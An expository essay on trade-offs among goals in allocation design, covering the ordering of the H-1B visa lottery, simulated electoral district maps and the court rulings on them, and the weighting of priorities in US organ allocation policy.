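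The US government had the same problem with the H-1B visa, which lets companies hire skilled foreign workers temporarily. In a 2004 law, Congress made 65,000 visas a year available to all eligible applicants and reserved another 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from US institutions. It left the processing order to the immigration agency, which had used four different procedures by 2020.

*Immigration Lottery Design* (Pathak, Rees-Jones and Sönmez, 2025) compared them using average demand from fiscal years 2013 to 2017, when about 56,000 people with advanced degrees and 137,000 others applied each year.

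| Fiscal years | Visas filled first | Ranking of applicants | Visas for advanced degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | General | One order for both groups of visas | 38,834 |
| 2006–2008 | Reserved | One order for both groups of visas | 24,630 |
| 2009–2019 | Reserved | Separate lotteries | 33,495 |
| 2020 | General | Separate lotteries | 38,834 |

People with advanced degrees made up 29 percent of applicants, so they would have won 24,630 visas if the agency had put all 85,000 into one lottery with no reserve. The 2006–2008 procedure would have given them the same number, so reserving 20,000 visas would not have helped them at this level of demand.

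The agency seems to have made the two largest changes for administrative reasons, and neither attracted much attention. In 2005 it had already awarded the general visas when the law took effect, so it added the reserved ones afterward. It reversed the order the next year, which on these figures reduced the number of visas going to people with advanced degrees by about 14,000. In 2008 it introduced separate lotteries because employers were rushing to file on the first day, and this raised the number by almost 9,000.

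The Trump administration's 2019 reform was the smallest of the three, with an effect of about 5,300 visas, but it was the only one meant to help people with advanced degrees. The government publicized it widely. The agency had forecast that the number of people with advanced degrees would rise by up to 16 percent, and the law firm BAL reported a rise of 11 percent in the first year.

Publishing the order might not have alerted many people to the earlier changes. Pathak and colleagues describe an experiment in which a representative sample of Americans chose between ways of running a reserve for schools or visas. About 40 percent chose as if the order made no difference, and almost nobody showed a full understanding of its effect. They would probably have learned more from a table of who gets in under each order.

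## Testing whether the goals conflict: fair district maps

American states redraw their electoral districts every ten years, after the census. A party that controls the process can gerrymander, or draw the lines to win more seats than it otherwise would. In 1961 the economist William Vickrey hoped that computers could take over the drawing entirely, through "an automatic and impersonal procedure." Politicians could argue about criteria, such as equal population and compact shapes, but a program would turn those criteria into a map, and nobody could submit a map of their own.

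He thought it would be fairly easy to write rules that did almost as well as a truly disinterested commission, as long as politicians could not predict which map a criterion would produce. If they could, they would choose the criterion that gave them the map they wanted.

Micah Altman argued in *Is Automation the Answer?*, written at Caltech in the 1990s, that a program can pursue a goal without favoring anyone, but the result also depends on which goal people choose and where voters live. He saw no general agreement that any goal was neutral. One method from the 1960s drew a large central district with the others radiating from it. Arizona's 1980 plan used that layout, which looks purely geometric, for a racial gerrymander.

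Weighting the goals was also difficult: when researchers asked political scientists to weigh just two common goals against each other, their answers differed widely. Altman expected automation to shift the argument from the goals to the mathematical details of their definitions. He also expected it to push aside goals that are hard to quantify, such as keeping a community together.

His remaining objection was technical. Finding the best possible map is so hard that real programs improve a starting map by trial and error, and someone has to choose that starting map. This matters less now, because newer programs can generate billions of maps and get much the same range of results from different starting points. Mexico has used a largely automated process for decades. Even with faster computers, though, someone still has to define what makes a map good.

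### Four ways to score a map

Two common measures of how compact a district's shape is can rank the same districts differently. The Reock score divides a district's area by the area of the smallest circle that encloses it, so it penalizes long districts. The Polsby-Popper score divides the area by that of a circle with the same perimeter, so it penalizes ragged borders. A smooth rectangle four times as long as it is wide scores 0.30 on Reock and 0.50 on Polsby-Popper. A square with borders that zigzag enough to double their length scores about 0.6 on Reock and 0.2 on Polsby-Popper, so it is the more compact of the two shapes only by Reock.

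The other measures concern votes. Suppose a state has ten districts with 100 voters each. Everyone votes, and party A gets 600 of the 1,000 votes. Proportionality means that a party's share of seats matches its share of votes, so A should win six districts.

The efficiency gap is the difference between the two parties' wasted votes, divided by all the votes cast. A vote is wasted if it goes to a losing candidate, or to a winner who already has the 50 votes needed. If A wins seven districts, it needs 350 of its 600 votes and wastes 250. B needs 150 of its 400 votes to win the other three and also wastes 250, so the gap is zero. If A wins only six districts, its proportional share, it wastes 300 votes and B wastes 200, so the gap is 10 percent.

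With equal turnout across districts, a zero efficiency gap means that a party gets two percentage points of seats above 50 for each point of the vote above 50. A party with 60 percent of the vote would therefore get 70 percent of the seats, compared with 60 percent under proportional representation. The two standards give the same result when the parties are tied and similar results when they are nearly tied. With 52 percent of the vote, a party would get 54 percent of the seats under a zero gap and 52 percent under proportional representation.

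Competitiveness is how close the races are. Researchers often measure it by the winners' average margin or by the share of districts won by fewer than ten points. DeFord, Duchin and Solomon (2020) observed in *A Computational Approach to Measuring Vote Elasticity and Competitiveness* that reform efforts in several states have included such scores.

A map can have an efficiency gap of zero even if none of its districts are competitive. In the 60–40 state, the gap would be zero if B's voters filled three districts completely and A won the other seven by about 86 to 14. Benadè, Ho-Nguyen and Hooker (2021), in *Political Districting without Geography*, consider the gap unsuitable as an objective partly for this reason.

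### Close races against proportional seats

Now suppose the parties are tied across the state. The most competitive map has ten districts that each split 50–50. If one voter in every hundred switches from B to A, A wins all ten seats with 51 percent of the vote. A different map might have five districts that favor A by 60–40 and five that favor B by the same margin. Each party wins five seats with or without the switch, but none of the races is close.

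Benadè and colleagues studied this clash by ignoring geography. They let an imaginary mapmaker put any voters in any district, so their results follow from arithmetic alone. If every winner leads by the same margin, then

larger party's share of seats = 1/2 + statewide lead / (2 × lead in each district)

The larger party's statewide lead is the total votes it wins by in some districts minus the total it loses by in the others. When every race is close, each win adds little to that lead, so the party must win many more districts than it loses to produce a statewide lead of, say, 4 points (a 52 to 48 split).

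| Winner's lead in every district | Seats for the party with 48% of the vote |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 40% |
| 8 points | 25% |
| 4 points | none |

At 4 points, every district is a copy of the state, and the smaller party loses everywhere.

But the leads don't have to be equal. Benadè and colleagues point out that a mapmaker can make many districts very close by leaving the others lopsided. In the 60–40 state, two districts could contain only A's voters, and each party could narrowly win four of the other eight. A would then get its proportional six seats, and eight of the ten races would be close.

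This kind of proportionality is fragile. If B gains one point in every district, it wins all eight close seats with 41 percent of the vote, as many as it could win with that share by gerrymandering.

### How to test for a conflict

Arithmetic can show that two goals may conflict, but a particular state may still have maps that do well on both. To find out whether it does, researchers generate many lawful maps, score each one on every goal and look for the trade-off frontier. A map is on the frontier if no other map does better on one goal without doing worse on another. Four invented maps show how this works.

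| Map | Counties split | Efficiency gap |
|---|---|---|
| P | 12 | 9% |
| Q | 10 | 4% |
| R | 7 | 6% |
| S | 13 | 2% |

Map Q splits fewer counties than P and has a smaller gap, so anyone who cares about these two goals can reject P, whatever weight they give to each. Maps Q, R and S are on the frontier, and choosing among them requires deciding how much each goal matters. A person will take R if they care mostly about counties and S if they care mostly about the parties.

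The shape of the frontier shows how much the weights matter. If one map scores close to the best available on both goals, people with quite different weights may accept it. They probably won't agree on a map if every improvement on one goal makes the other much worse.

Reformers in Ohio ran a version of this test by holding a contest in which members of the public drew congressional districts. They ranked the entries by a formula that rewarded maps for keeping counties whole, making districts compact, creating close races, and matching each party's share of districts to its support.

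One of these definitions, the contest's measure of compactness, drew the kind of technical criticism Altman had predicted. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, objected that the measure penalized squiggly borders. It said this did little to stop districts from sprawling and punished mapmakers for following the irregular outlines of Noble County or the city of Columbus. The center counted more than 30 ways to measure compactness and preferred one based on how far a district stretches from its core.

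The entries nevertheless suggested that the goals were compatible. Altman and Michael McDonald compared Ohio plans on partisan fairness, competitiveness and minority representation. They found that the frontier was "quite flat" for each pair, and that a map could do relatively well on all three. Brookings (2014) reported that, by reducing partisan advantage, the public's plans improved competitiveness and kept more counties whole without threatening districts where minorities were a majority.

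Contest entries are good evidence that such maps exist, since one map is enough to prove it. They are weaker evidence of how hard such maps are to find or what most lawful maps look like, because volunteers draw maps to win the contest. The entries also come from a single state.

### Fourteen billion maps

The largest test so far is in *Redistricting Without Tradeoffs* (2026), by the Harvard law professor Nicholas Stephanopoulos. He worked with two computer scientists, whose program starts from a random map. It merges two neighboring districts and splits the combined area at random into two new ones. It does this 50 million times, and the researchers keep every 2,500th map, which leaves 20,000. The settings favor compact districts, limit how many counties the map divides, and keep district populations nearly equal.

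They made 14 such runs for Congress and for each house of the legislature in Florida, Illinois, Michigan, New York, North Carolina, Ohio and Wisconsin, for a total of 14.7 billion maps. They scored the maps they kept on compactness, county splits, the efficiency gap, competitiveness and the share of districts in which minority voters can usually elect the candidate they prefer. The vote totals came from elections between 2016 and 2020. Stephanopoulos then repeated the analysis on an existing collection, produced by a different program, of 5,000 congressional maps for each of the 44 states with at least two districts.

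One of his two main tests was the correlation between each pair of goals. The correlation is zero if a map's score on one goal doesn't help predict its score on the other, and 1 or −1 if it predicts it perfectly. In North Carolina's congressional maps, compactness and county splits had a correlation of −0.06. The efficiency gap had correlations of 0.14 or less with compactness, county splits and the winners' margins.

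The one stronger link in North Carolina was that maps with more districts for minority voters tended to have a smaller efficiency gap (a correlation of −0.36). This goes against the view of many scholars that creating such districts packs Democrats together and loses the party seats elsewhere.

For the other test, Stephanopoulos drew a rectangle with the two ends of the frontier at opposite corners and calculated what fraction of the rectangle's area was out of reach. A ratio near 0 means that one map can do almost as well as possible on both goals. A straight line between the two ends would give a ratio of 0.5, and anything higher means a steep trade-off. For compactness and county splits in North Carolina, the ratio was 0.165.

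| | Seven states, Congress and legislatures | 44 states, Congress only |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations calculated | 143 | 203 |
| Weaker than 0.1 | 105 | 96 |
| Stronger than 0.3 | 9 | 33 |
| Frontier ratios below 0.5 | 137 of 143 | 164 of 192 |
| Comparisons in which a simulated map beat the enacted plan on both goals | 114 of 143 | 178 of 205 |

Four of the nine stronger correlations in the seven states were trade-offs. In the other five, maps that did better on one goal tended to do better on the other. The largest trade-off was in New York, where more competitive congressional maps tended to have larger efficiency gaps (−0.58). Correlations were generally stronger in states with eight or fewer congressional districts, perhaps because those states have fewer possible maps.

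Five goals could be compatible in pairs and still be impossible to satisfy all at once. To check this, Stephanopoulos looked for North Carolina maps that ranked in the top quarter on compactness, county splits and competitiveness, and in the top tenth on partisan fairness and minority representation. He shows four such maps, with quite different boundaries. If the five goals were unrelated, about three maps in 20,000 would meet all five thresholds by chance, so the result fits his conclusion. That low rate also means that a mapmaker who wants to meet all five goals has to search for a map that does.

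Stephanopoulos suggests that many judges and scholars believe the goals conflict because they imagine making small changes to one particular map. He tested the effect of such changes on the plan that court-appointed experts drew for North Carolina's 2022 election. When the program made up to 100 random changes to it, the maps usually became less compact and split counties more. Yet 948 of the 20,000 maps from the long run were better than the experts' plan on both measures. A commission that starts from a draft and adjusts it may therefore run into conflicts that a fresh map would avoid.

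### Why the arithmetic and the simulations differ

Benadè and colleagues found that close races conflict sharply with proportional seats, while Stephanopoulos found that close races and fairness were, if anything, mildly complementary. Both results can be right, because the simulated maps rarely reach the range where the conflict is severe.

Stephanopoulos defines a winner's margin as the winner's share of the vote minus 50 percent. In his four best maps, the average margin is at most 7.9 points, so the average winner gets up to 58 percent of the vote and leads the loser by about 16 points. In a state that splits 51 to 49, the formula gives the smaller party 44 percent of the seats if the lead is 16 points, but 25 percent if it is 4 points. A "competitive" map in the simulations is one with closer races than most other maps, so it can still have many safe seats.

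The two studies also define fairness differently. Stephanopoulos, who helped invent the efficiency gap, uses it as his main measure and a related measure as a check, but he does not test proportionality. This makes little difference in North Carolina or Wisconsin, where the parties have similar support, but in a 60–40 state the fair seat shares under the two standards differ by ten percentage points.

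The arithmetic also implies that fairness and competitiveness should conflict most in lopsided states, and several of his exceptions fit this pattern. Besides New York, the larger states with a noticeable trade-off between the two goals were California, Tennessee and Virginia, and of these only Virginia is fairly evenly split between the parties. However, when he averaged across all pairs of goals, he found no general link between a state's party balance and how strongly its goals were correlated.

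A weak correlation can also hide a bias that all the maps share. In an earlier study that Stephanopoulos cites, Jowei Chen and Jonathan Rodden simulated districts without using any party data. In about half the states they could simulate, the maps favored Republicans by more than 5 percent of the seats on average, because many Democrats live in dense city neighborhoods where their candidates win by landslides. If every map leans the same way, compactness will not correlate with the lean. Stephanopoulos could correctly reply that fair maps are also possible in most states, but Vickrey's program selects only for compactness and equal population, so it would pick a fair map only by chance.

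In a few states, no fair map is available. About 30 percent of voters in Massachusetts are Republicans, but they are spread so evenly that no lawful map gives them a single district, according to Benadè and colleagues. Every simulated map of Idaho had the same efficiency gap, 18.8 percent. Because the gap never varied, it couldn't be correlated with anything, so Idaho isn't in the count of correlations for partisan fairness. The low count of trade-offs therefore omits some states where geography makes a fair map impossible.

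Stephanopoulos acknowledges other limits. His maps do not follow each state's exact legal requirements. They leave out communities of interest (groups of neighbors who want to stay in one district) because there is no accepted way to measure them. They also do not try to keep old districts largely intact, which 11 states require or allow and which might rule out most of the maps. Because his scores describe whole states, they could miss local conflicts, such as a town on an irregular coastline that has to choose between a compact district and one that follows the coast. Changes in voting patterns since 2020 could also alter the results for everything except compactness and county splits.

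Most of these limits concern how far the finding extends. For the goals he measured, legislatures in most of the larger states can't blame compactness or county lines for a heavily biased map.

### When a feasible goal has opponents

Few states use better maps, even though they are easy to find. In the seven states, the enacted plans that fell short of the frontier were typically more than four standard deviations from it, a very long way on the scale of the simulated maps. The congressional plan in Democratic-leaning Illinois averaged more than ten standard deviations from the frontier.

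The simplest explanation is that the people who drew these maps wanted something that was not on the list of goals. In Ohio, the public's plans did better on the listed goals by giving up partisan advantage. Brookings called this "a tradeoff we should gladly accept", but a party that expects to lose two or three seats has a reason to reject it, whatever the evidence about compactness.

North Carolina replaced the court-drawn plan after a single election. Donald Trump won the state by 3.2 points in 2024, and under the Republican legislature's new plan, Republicans won 10 of the 14 congressional seats. Their median winning margin was almost 20 points. The plan was neither fair, as measured by the efficiency gap, nor competitive, although thousands of simulated maps were better on both measures. In 2025 the legislature redrew the plan to favor Republicans even more.

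Hidden aims of this kind can make two other goals seem to conflict. In the early 1990s, the US attorney general suggested that North Carolina create a compact majority-Black district in the southeast of the state. The Democratic legislature drew a long, winding one instead, which became a famous example of sacrificing compactness to represent minority voters. In the litigation that followed, dissenting justices attributed the district's shape to the legislature's wish to protect incumbents and help the Democrats. By their account, Black voters could have had a compact district if the legislature had not also pursued those aims.

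A frontier test can show that a map sacrificed more of one stated goal than the others required. The mapmakers then can't blame a conflict between those goals, and have to give another reason or admit the unstated one. The test can't make them give up power, and it doesn't settle whether a party is entitled to use its control of the map, which is a disagreement about ends.

### What courts have done with the measures

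In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), another North Carolina case, the Supreme Court held that federal courts can't decide claims of partisan gerrymandering under the Constitution, because no one had offered a standard that judges could apply. One proposal was to condemn maps that disregarded traditional criteria such as compactness and county lines. The Court answered that a judge would have to rank those criteria and "weigh how much deviation from each to allow". It also thought that following the criteria often favors one party anyway.

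Stephanopoulos, who has filed briefs in support of people challenging maps, argues that his findings refute this reasoning. If a state can nearly always have districts that are compact and also respect counties, a court can demand both without ranking them. This answers the worry about ranking, but the worry about deviation remains because a judge would still have to decide how compact is compact enough, which the simulations cannot determine.

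He also agrees that the proposed standard was bad, for a different reason. With modern software, a party can easily draw maps that respect every traditional criterion and still lock in its advantage.

In her dissent, Justice Elena Kagan supported another use of simulated maps. A court would rank them by how much they favor one party and see where the state's actual plan falls. If the plan is more extreme than nearly all of them, its lean is probably deliberate. The court would compare the plan with what the state's own geography and criteria would usually produce, rather than check whether the state has reached the frontier, so it wouldn't blame the legislature for a lean that comes from where people live.

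Many state courts still hear these cases under their own constitutions. They commonly ask whether the legislature intended to favor its party, whether the map has a large and lasting bias, and whether a legitimate aim explains the bias. In 2023, New Mexico's highest court adopted this test from Kagan's dissent. The last question is about trade-offs, and courts can answer it directly with simulated maps. If many of these maps achieve the aim without the bias, the aim doesn't explain the bias.

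In *Adams v. DeWine* (2022), Ohio defended its congressional plan before the state supreme court by arguing that the plan maximized the number of competitive districts. The court struck the plan down under the state constitution and gave the legislature 30 days to pass one "not dictated by partisan considerations". In Wisconsin, lawyers and their technical experts used simulated maps to challenge the state's legislative districts. Amunson, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), who took part in that case, wrote a guide for the lawsuits they expect after the 2030 census.

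State rulings can be short-lived. North Carolina's supreme court struck down the legislature's congressional plan in 2022, which led to the court-drawn plan. The court withdrew its decision the following year, although the measures had not changed.

Courts have taken a different approach in cases about race. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act protects minority voters from having less opportunity than others to elect the representatives they want. To win, the people suing had to show that the state could draw another reasonably shaped district where minority voters were a majority. The claim failed if the extra district would have to break the traditional criteria, so trade-offs were central to the test. In *Allen v. Milligan* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected Alabama's request to judge its map against simulated maps drawn without any racial data.

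A year later, in a South Carolina case about districts drawn mainly by race, the Court accepted simulated maps as evidence only if they accounted for all of the state's nonracial criteria, including the legislature's partisan interests.

The Court extended this idea to the Voting Rights Act in *Louisiana v. Callais*, decided on April 29, 2026. According to *Redistricting Without Tradeoffs*, the example maps that challengers offer must now also achieve the state's political goals, which may include partisan advantage. Stephanopoulos expects many challengers to be unable to meet this requirement.

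Suppose a Republican legislature has drawn a map that gives its party six of seven seats. Challengers produce another map that is just as compact, splits no more counties and adds a district in which Black voters can elect the candidate they prefer. That candidate will usually be a Democrat, so the new map gives Republicans five seats. Before *Callais*, the challengers could argue that their map gave up nothing that mattered legally, but now a court can reject it because Republicans would lose a seat.

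The Court has in effect added partisan advantage to the goals that a map must satisfy, since the challengers' map fails without it, however well it meets the others. Under *Rucho*, voters can't challenge partisan advantage in federal court, but under *Callais* a state can rely on it to defeat a map that would give minority voters another district.

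## Asking people how to weigh the goals

Simulated maps can rule out a districting plan that does worse than necessary on every stated goal, but choosing among the plans on the frontier still requires weighting the goals. The transplant network faced the same problem in allocating organs, and it tried to set the weights by asking people.

In 2018 the OPTN decided to rebuild its rules for every organ around a design called continuous distribution. The older rules sorted patients into categories, and everyone in a higher category came before everyone in a lower one. OPTN (2021) complained that this "draws hard boundaries between types of patients", such as those inside and outside a circle around the donor's hospital.

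Under continuous distribution, a patient earns points for several attributes, such as urgency, waiting time or closeness to the donor, and the total decides the ranking. Each attribute has a scale from 0 to 1 and a weight, and the patient's points for that attribute are their position on the scale multiplied by the weight. To add up points, a committee has to decide how many miles a given amount of urgency is worth, which it doesn't have to do when it only puts categories in order.

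### The weights hidden in the old lung rule

The lung rule drew six zones around the donor's hospital, the innermost with a radius of 250 nautical miles. Combined with age and blood type, the zones made 36 categories. Within a category, patients aged 12 or older were ranked by their lung allocation score, which runs from 0 to 100 and depends mostly on how likely they are to die without a transplant. A patient with a score of 90 who was 251 miles away therefore ranked behind a patient with a score of 30 who was 249 miles away.

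Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, looked for the weights that best reproduced these rankings. They took 6,466 lists the computer produced for adult donors in 2018, each with about 400 patients, and analyzed them as if they were a person's choices. In the formula they fitted, each point of the lung allocation score adds 0.040, each nautical mile subtracts 0.007, and blood type and age add or subtract fixed amounts. The formula's rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the real ones.

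To compare the attributes, they calculated the largest difference each could make among the patients in the data.

| Attribute | Range in the data | Largest difference in points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0 to 4,415 nautical miles | 30.9 | 81% |
| Lung allocation score | 0 to 96 | 3.8 | 10% |
| Blood type | same as donor's, or not | 2.0 | 5% |
| Age | under 12, or older | 1.6 | 4% |

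Farr, a member of the network's board, told a medical conference about the 81 percent in *The Continuous Distribution Model* (2022). Farr called it "very different" from what came next, when the network asked people for their priorities.

The 81 percent figure exaggerates a real contrast, because some patients on the lists were more than 4,000 miles from the donor. If the lists had included only patients within 500 miles, distance could have made a difference of 3.5 points under the same formula, and its share would have fallen to 32 percent, slightly less than the lung allocation score's. In both cases, 25 points on the lung allocation score offset 143 nautical miles. That rate describes the old rule better than any percentage.

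Even the rate is an average of two extremes. Distance had no effect on priority within a zone, but it outweighed everything else across a zone boundary. Stewart and colleagues compare a patient with a score of 50 who is 200 miles away with one who has a score of 90 and is 251 miles away. The old rule put the nearer patient first, while their formula gives that patient 1.6 points and the sicker one 2.9. They caution that the weights they found may not be the ones policymakers intended, and they considered the analysis most useful for comparing the old rule with what people believed the weights should be.

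### Turning comparisons into weights

The OPTN used the analytic hierarchy process (AHP) to find out what people believed. AHP derives weights from comparisons of considerations two at a time. A participant chooses which consideration matters more, then rates how much more on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely important).

Suppose Nora thinks urgency matters three times as much as survival after a transplant, survival three times as much as waiting time, and urgency nine times as much as waiting time. Her weights are then in the ratio 9:3:1, or 0.692, 0.231 and 0.077 when scaled to add up to 1. Her answers are consistent because 3 × 3 = 9. If she had answered 5 to the last comparison, no set of weights would match all three answers, and the method would give the closest fit, about 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10. The scale itself can cause such mismatches. Someone who answers 5 to each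 of the first two comparisons would have to answer 25 to the third to be consistent, but the scale stops at 9.

Omar has the opposite priorities, 1:3:9. There are two common ways to combine his weights with Nora's. The geometric mean multiplies their two numbers for each consideration and takes the square root, which gives 3 every time, or a third of the total weight each. The other method scales each person's weights to sum to 1 and then averages them, which gives 0.385 for urgency, 0.231 for survival and 0.385 for waiting time. Neither Nora nor Omar holds either set of weights, and whether survival comes last or ties with the others depends on the method.

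The choice of method can also decide who gets a kidney. Suppose patient J scores 2 out of 10 for urgency, 10 for survival and 3 for waiting time, and patient K scores 7, 1 and 6.

| Weights | Patient J | Patient K |
|---|---|---|
| Nora's | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Omar's | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Geometric mean | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Average of scaled weights | 4.2 | 5.2 |

Nora and Omar both put K first, but combining their answers with the geometric mean puts J first. It gives survival a weight of 0.333, although both of them gave it 0.231. Averaging their scaled weights can't reverse a ranking they agree on, because each patient's score is then the average of Nora's score and Omar's. The argument for the geometric mean is that it makes exact opposites, such as "nine times as important" and "one-ninth as important", cancel out. Participants filling in an online form are unlikely to know that someone has to choose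 between these methods.

### What 431 people answered about kidneys

The kidney exercise ran on the OPTN's website from January 27 to March 23, 2022. Participants compared eight kinds of patient, two at a time. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports that 431 people took part.

| Group | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Transplant hospital professionals | 65% |
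| Other transplant, medical or research professionals | 11% |
| Patients (mostly transplant recipients and their relatives) | 10% |
| Organ procurement professionals | 8% |
| Tissue-matching laboratory professionals | 6% |
| General public and others | 1% |

The average answers to the individual comparisons fit a single order. Medically urgent patients ranked first, followed by those who are extremely hard to match. Children and people who had once donated an organ themselves were about even, ahead of patients likely to live as long as a very good kidney lasts. People who had waited 10 to 15 years ranked sixth of the eight, although waiting time had come to dominate the kidney rule before the reforms. Liver recipients whose kidneys had failed ranked seventh, and placement efficiency, which the exercise described as a patient very near the donor, ranked last.

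Urgency may have come first partly because giving urgent patients priority does little harm to other patients. The exercise defined an urgent patient as someone with no remaining way to get dialysis, and one participant said such patients are rare. A comparison of two patients doesn't show how many people of each kind are waiting.

Larkin warned the committee that the exercise was "not a public opinion survey" and that members should read the comments alongside the ratings. The plain average mostly reflects the ratings of hospital professionals. Larkin also reports an average that counts the six groups equally, but this gives too much weight to small groups. The group for the general public and others had about four participants, so each of them counted roughly 65 times as much as a hospital professional.

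The groups gave the attributes different weights, and people within the same group disagreed too. Many comparisons therefore came out as a moderate preference or a tie. A tie can mean that most people consider two claims equal, or that half strongly favor one and half the other. Participants were split over whether children or former donors should have priority. One saw "every reason to put prior living donors at the top", while another wanted to ask the donor to wait for the next kidney if the child was sicker.

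Some people used their comments to challenge the questions themselves, which covered only the weights in the formula and not its shape. Several said that nearness should count for more when the kidney is of poor quality, which a single weight can't express. Another objected to comparing children with patients who have long expected survival, because children usually do too. One wanted no priority for urgency in kidney allocation because hospitals could game it.

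### A weight needs a range

Four days after the exercise opened, the network changed its description of the "very nearby" patient, telling participants to assume that the other patient was very far away and that the kidney would need a very long flight. People who had already answered might have imagined the other patient in the next city.

The change matters because a weight applies to the full range of a scale. Suppose waiting time gets 15 of the 100 points in a score. If the scale runs from 0 to 15 years, each year is worth one point. If it stops at 5 years, each of the first five years is worth three points and later years are worth nothing. Two committee members could therefore agree on a weight of 15 percent while one values each of the first five years three times as much as the other does. Distance in the lung rule could count for 81 percent or 32 percent for the same reason.

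The kidney committee had this problem with blood type. Patients with type B blood have fewer compatible donors, and the committee didn't want the new score to reduce their access. Early results suggested that it might unless blood type had a very high weight. Larkin and White, in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata*, report that the committee instead changed the scale to use the number of patients competing for each compatible donor.

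Hard-to-match patients were a similar case. They had ranked second in the exercise, and the first simulations gave difficulty of matching 10 to 15 percent of the weight. Yet in every scenario, patients incompatible with at least 98 percent of donors got transplants at a lower rate than under the existing rule. Participants could hardly have known what percentage would preserve these patients' access.

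### Choosing outcomes and working back to weights

Those first simulations used extreme weights so that the committee could see how the attributes interacted. More weight on nearness shortened travel but reduced transplants for the hardest-to-match patients. Less weight on waiting time reduced transplants for Black patients and for people on dialysis for more than five years.

The committee then reversed the procedure by deciding which outcomes it wanted and having a computer search for weights that would produce them. It did this with researchers at MIT from November 2022 to March 2023. It wanted, for example, to keep children's high priority, equalize access between easy-to-match and hard-to-match patients, and give kidneys to the people who had waited longest. It also required that racial, gender and geographic disparities be no worse than under the existing rule.

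This was practical only because the researchers had made the simulations much faster. Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025), in *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, cut the time to simulate a year of allocation from over six hours to about 15 seconds. The 50,000 policies they simulated would take about nine days to run one after another, compared with about 34 years at the old speed.

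The team also tested what the committee could gain by relaxing a limit. They let travel distance rise by 10, 25 or 50 percent, and let the transplant rate of patients in the top fifth for expected survival fall by 3 or 5 percent. Allowing longer travel reduced disparities between groups and regions. Slightly lowering the transplant rate for the patients with the best survival prospects let people who had waited a long time get kidneys sooner. On March 14, 2023, the committee chose four policies for a fuller simulation.

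Weimer (2025), in *Evidence and Values in Continuous Distribution Design*, observes that weights had become design features in an optimization rather than primarily statements of values. This is an improvement in one respect, because a committee member can have a considered view about whether patients with good survival prospects should give up 5 percent of their transplants for people who have waited longest. It is much harder to judge whether waiting time should count for 12 or 15 percent of a score.

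But the list of outcomes still contained value judgments. The word "maintain" appears in many of its entries, so the existing rule became the standard for the new one without anyone having to defend it again. The committee also found no consensus on how to match kidneys to the four-fifths of patients outside the top group for expected survival, so it kept the existing approach and aimed for equal access among them. Somebody still has to choose among the four policies, which requires the same judgments about waiting, travel and survival that the exercise was meant to collect.

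The exercise did not bind the committee. Participants had put nearness last, but travel kept coming up in public comments, and the committee decided to limit the median distance that kidneys travel. Someone who sees the participants' weights as a kind of vote could object. The decision looks more reasonable if the weights were rough first guesses from people who had not yet seen the consequences.

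The new lung score took effect in March 2023. In *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and Bertsimas expected it to reduce deaths on the waiting list by about 20 percent. The kidney version was still unfinished when the network paused continuous distribution in 2025–2026.

### When exact weights matter

Researchers have tried similar methods outside the official process. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, studied kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. They first asked 100 people online which traits a kidney policy should and should not consider. Age, drinking and general health got the most support, though the researchers had mentioned age as an example. Most participants did not think race was an acceptable factor.

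Another 289 people then chose between patients who were 30 or 70, drank rarely or heavily, and had either no other major illness or skin cancer in remission. From these choices the researchers estimated a score for each kind of patient, such that

chance that people choose patient 1 over patient 2 = score 1 / (score 1 + score 2)

A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, and the same patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.24. The formula predicts that about 81 percent of people would choose the healthy patient. The scores will be far apart if nearly everyone has the same slight preference, so, as Freedman and colleagues point out, the gap does not mean that saving the healthy patient is four times as important. AI developers often fit the same kind of model to people's choices between two answers.

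Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties. Their program first found the largest possible number of transplants, then chose among the ways to achieve it. In simulations, patients with the highest score got a match almost twice as often as those with the lowest. When the researchers replaced the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order (1, 0.999, 0.998 and so on), the results barely changed.

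The exact weights mattered little here because the program never used them to choose one patient over two. But in a composite score, the size of the weights can decide who comes first, as it did for patients J and K. Freedman and colleagues did not recommend using their weights in a real exchange. They thought that would need input from patients, donors and doctors.

WeBuildAI, a project with the Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue, avoided averaging weights. The charity decides which of hundreds of organizations, such as food pantries, receives a donation. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) describes how the project built a separate model for each of 18 donors, volunteers, recipients and staff members. The models used eight features, including travel time, local poverty and how long an organization had gone without a donation.

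For each donation, every person's model ranks the organizations, and the project combines the rankings by the Borda rule. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests the same approach for groups of AI models. The Borda rule gives an organization more points the higher it ranks on each list, then adds up the points. If every model ranks one pantry above another, the combined list does too, so the rule would have preserved Nora and Omar's shared preference for patient K. A different weakness of the rule is that the order of two pantries can change because a third drops out.

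The models seem to have represented people fairly well. Many participants answered up to 100 comparisons, and *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) reports that the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90 percent accuracy. These participants knew the charity's work and answered with unusual care, which may not be true of strangers recruited online.

### Asking the same question again

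A model can also predict someone's answers correctly one day and fail a few days later because the person's answers have changed. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose between the same pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Individuals almost never changed their answers when nearly everyone agreed on the right patient, but on controversial pairs they departed from their usual answer about 10 to 18 percent of the time.

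One pair of patients split the participants almost evenly. Patient A would gain 10 years, had waited 5 years and supported an elderly relative. Patient B would gain 20 years, had waited 3 years and could work twice as many hours afterward, but was obese. On average, participants gave their usual answer to this pair 86 percent of the time. Few of the changed answers were slips, since participants used the confirmation screen to take back a choice less than 2 percent of the time.

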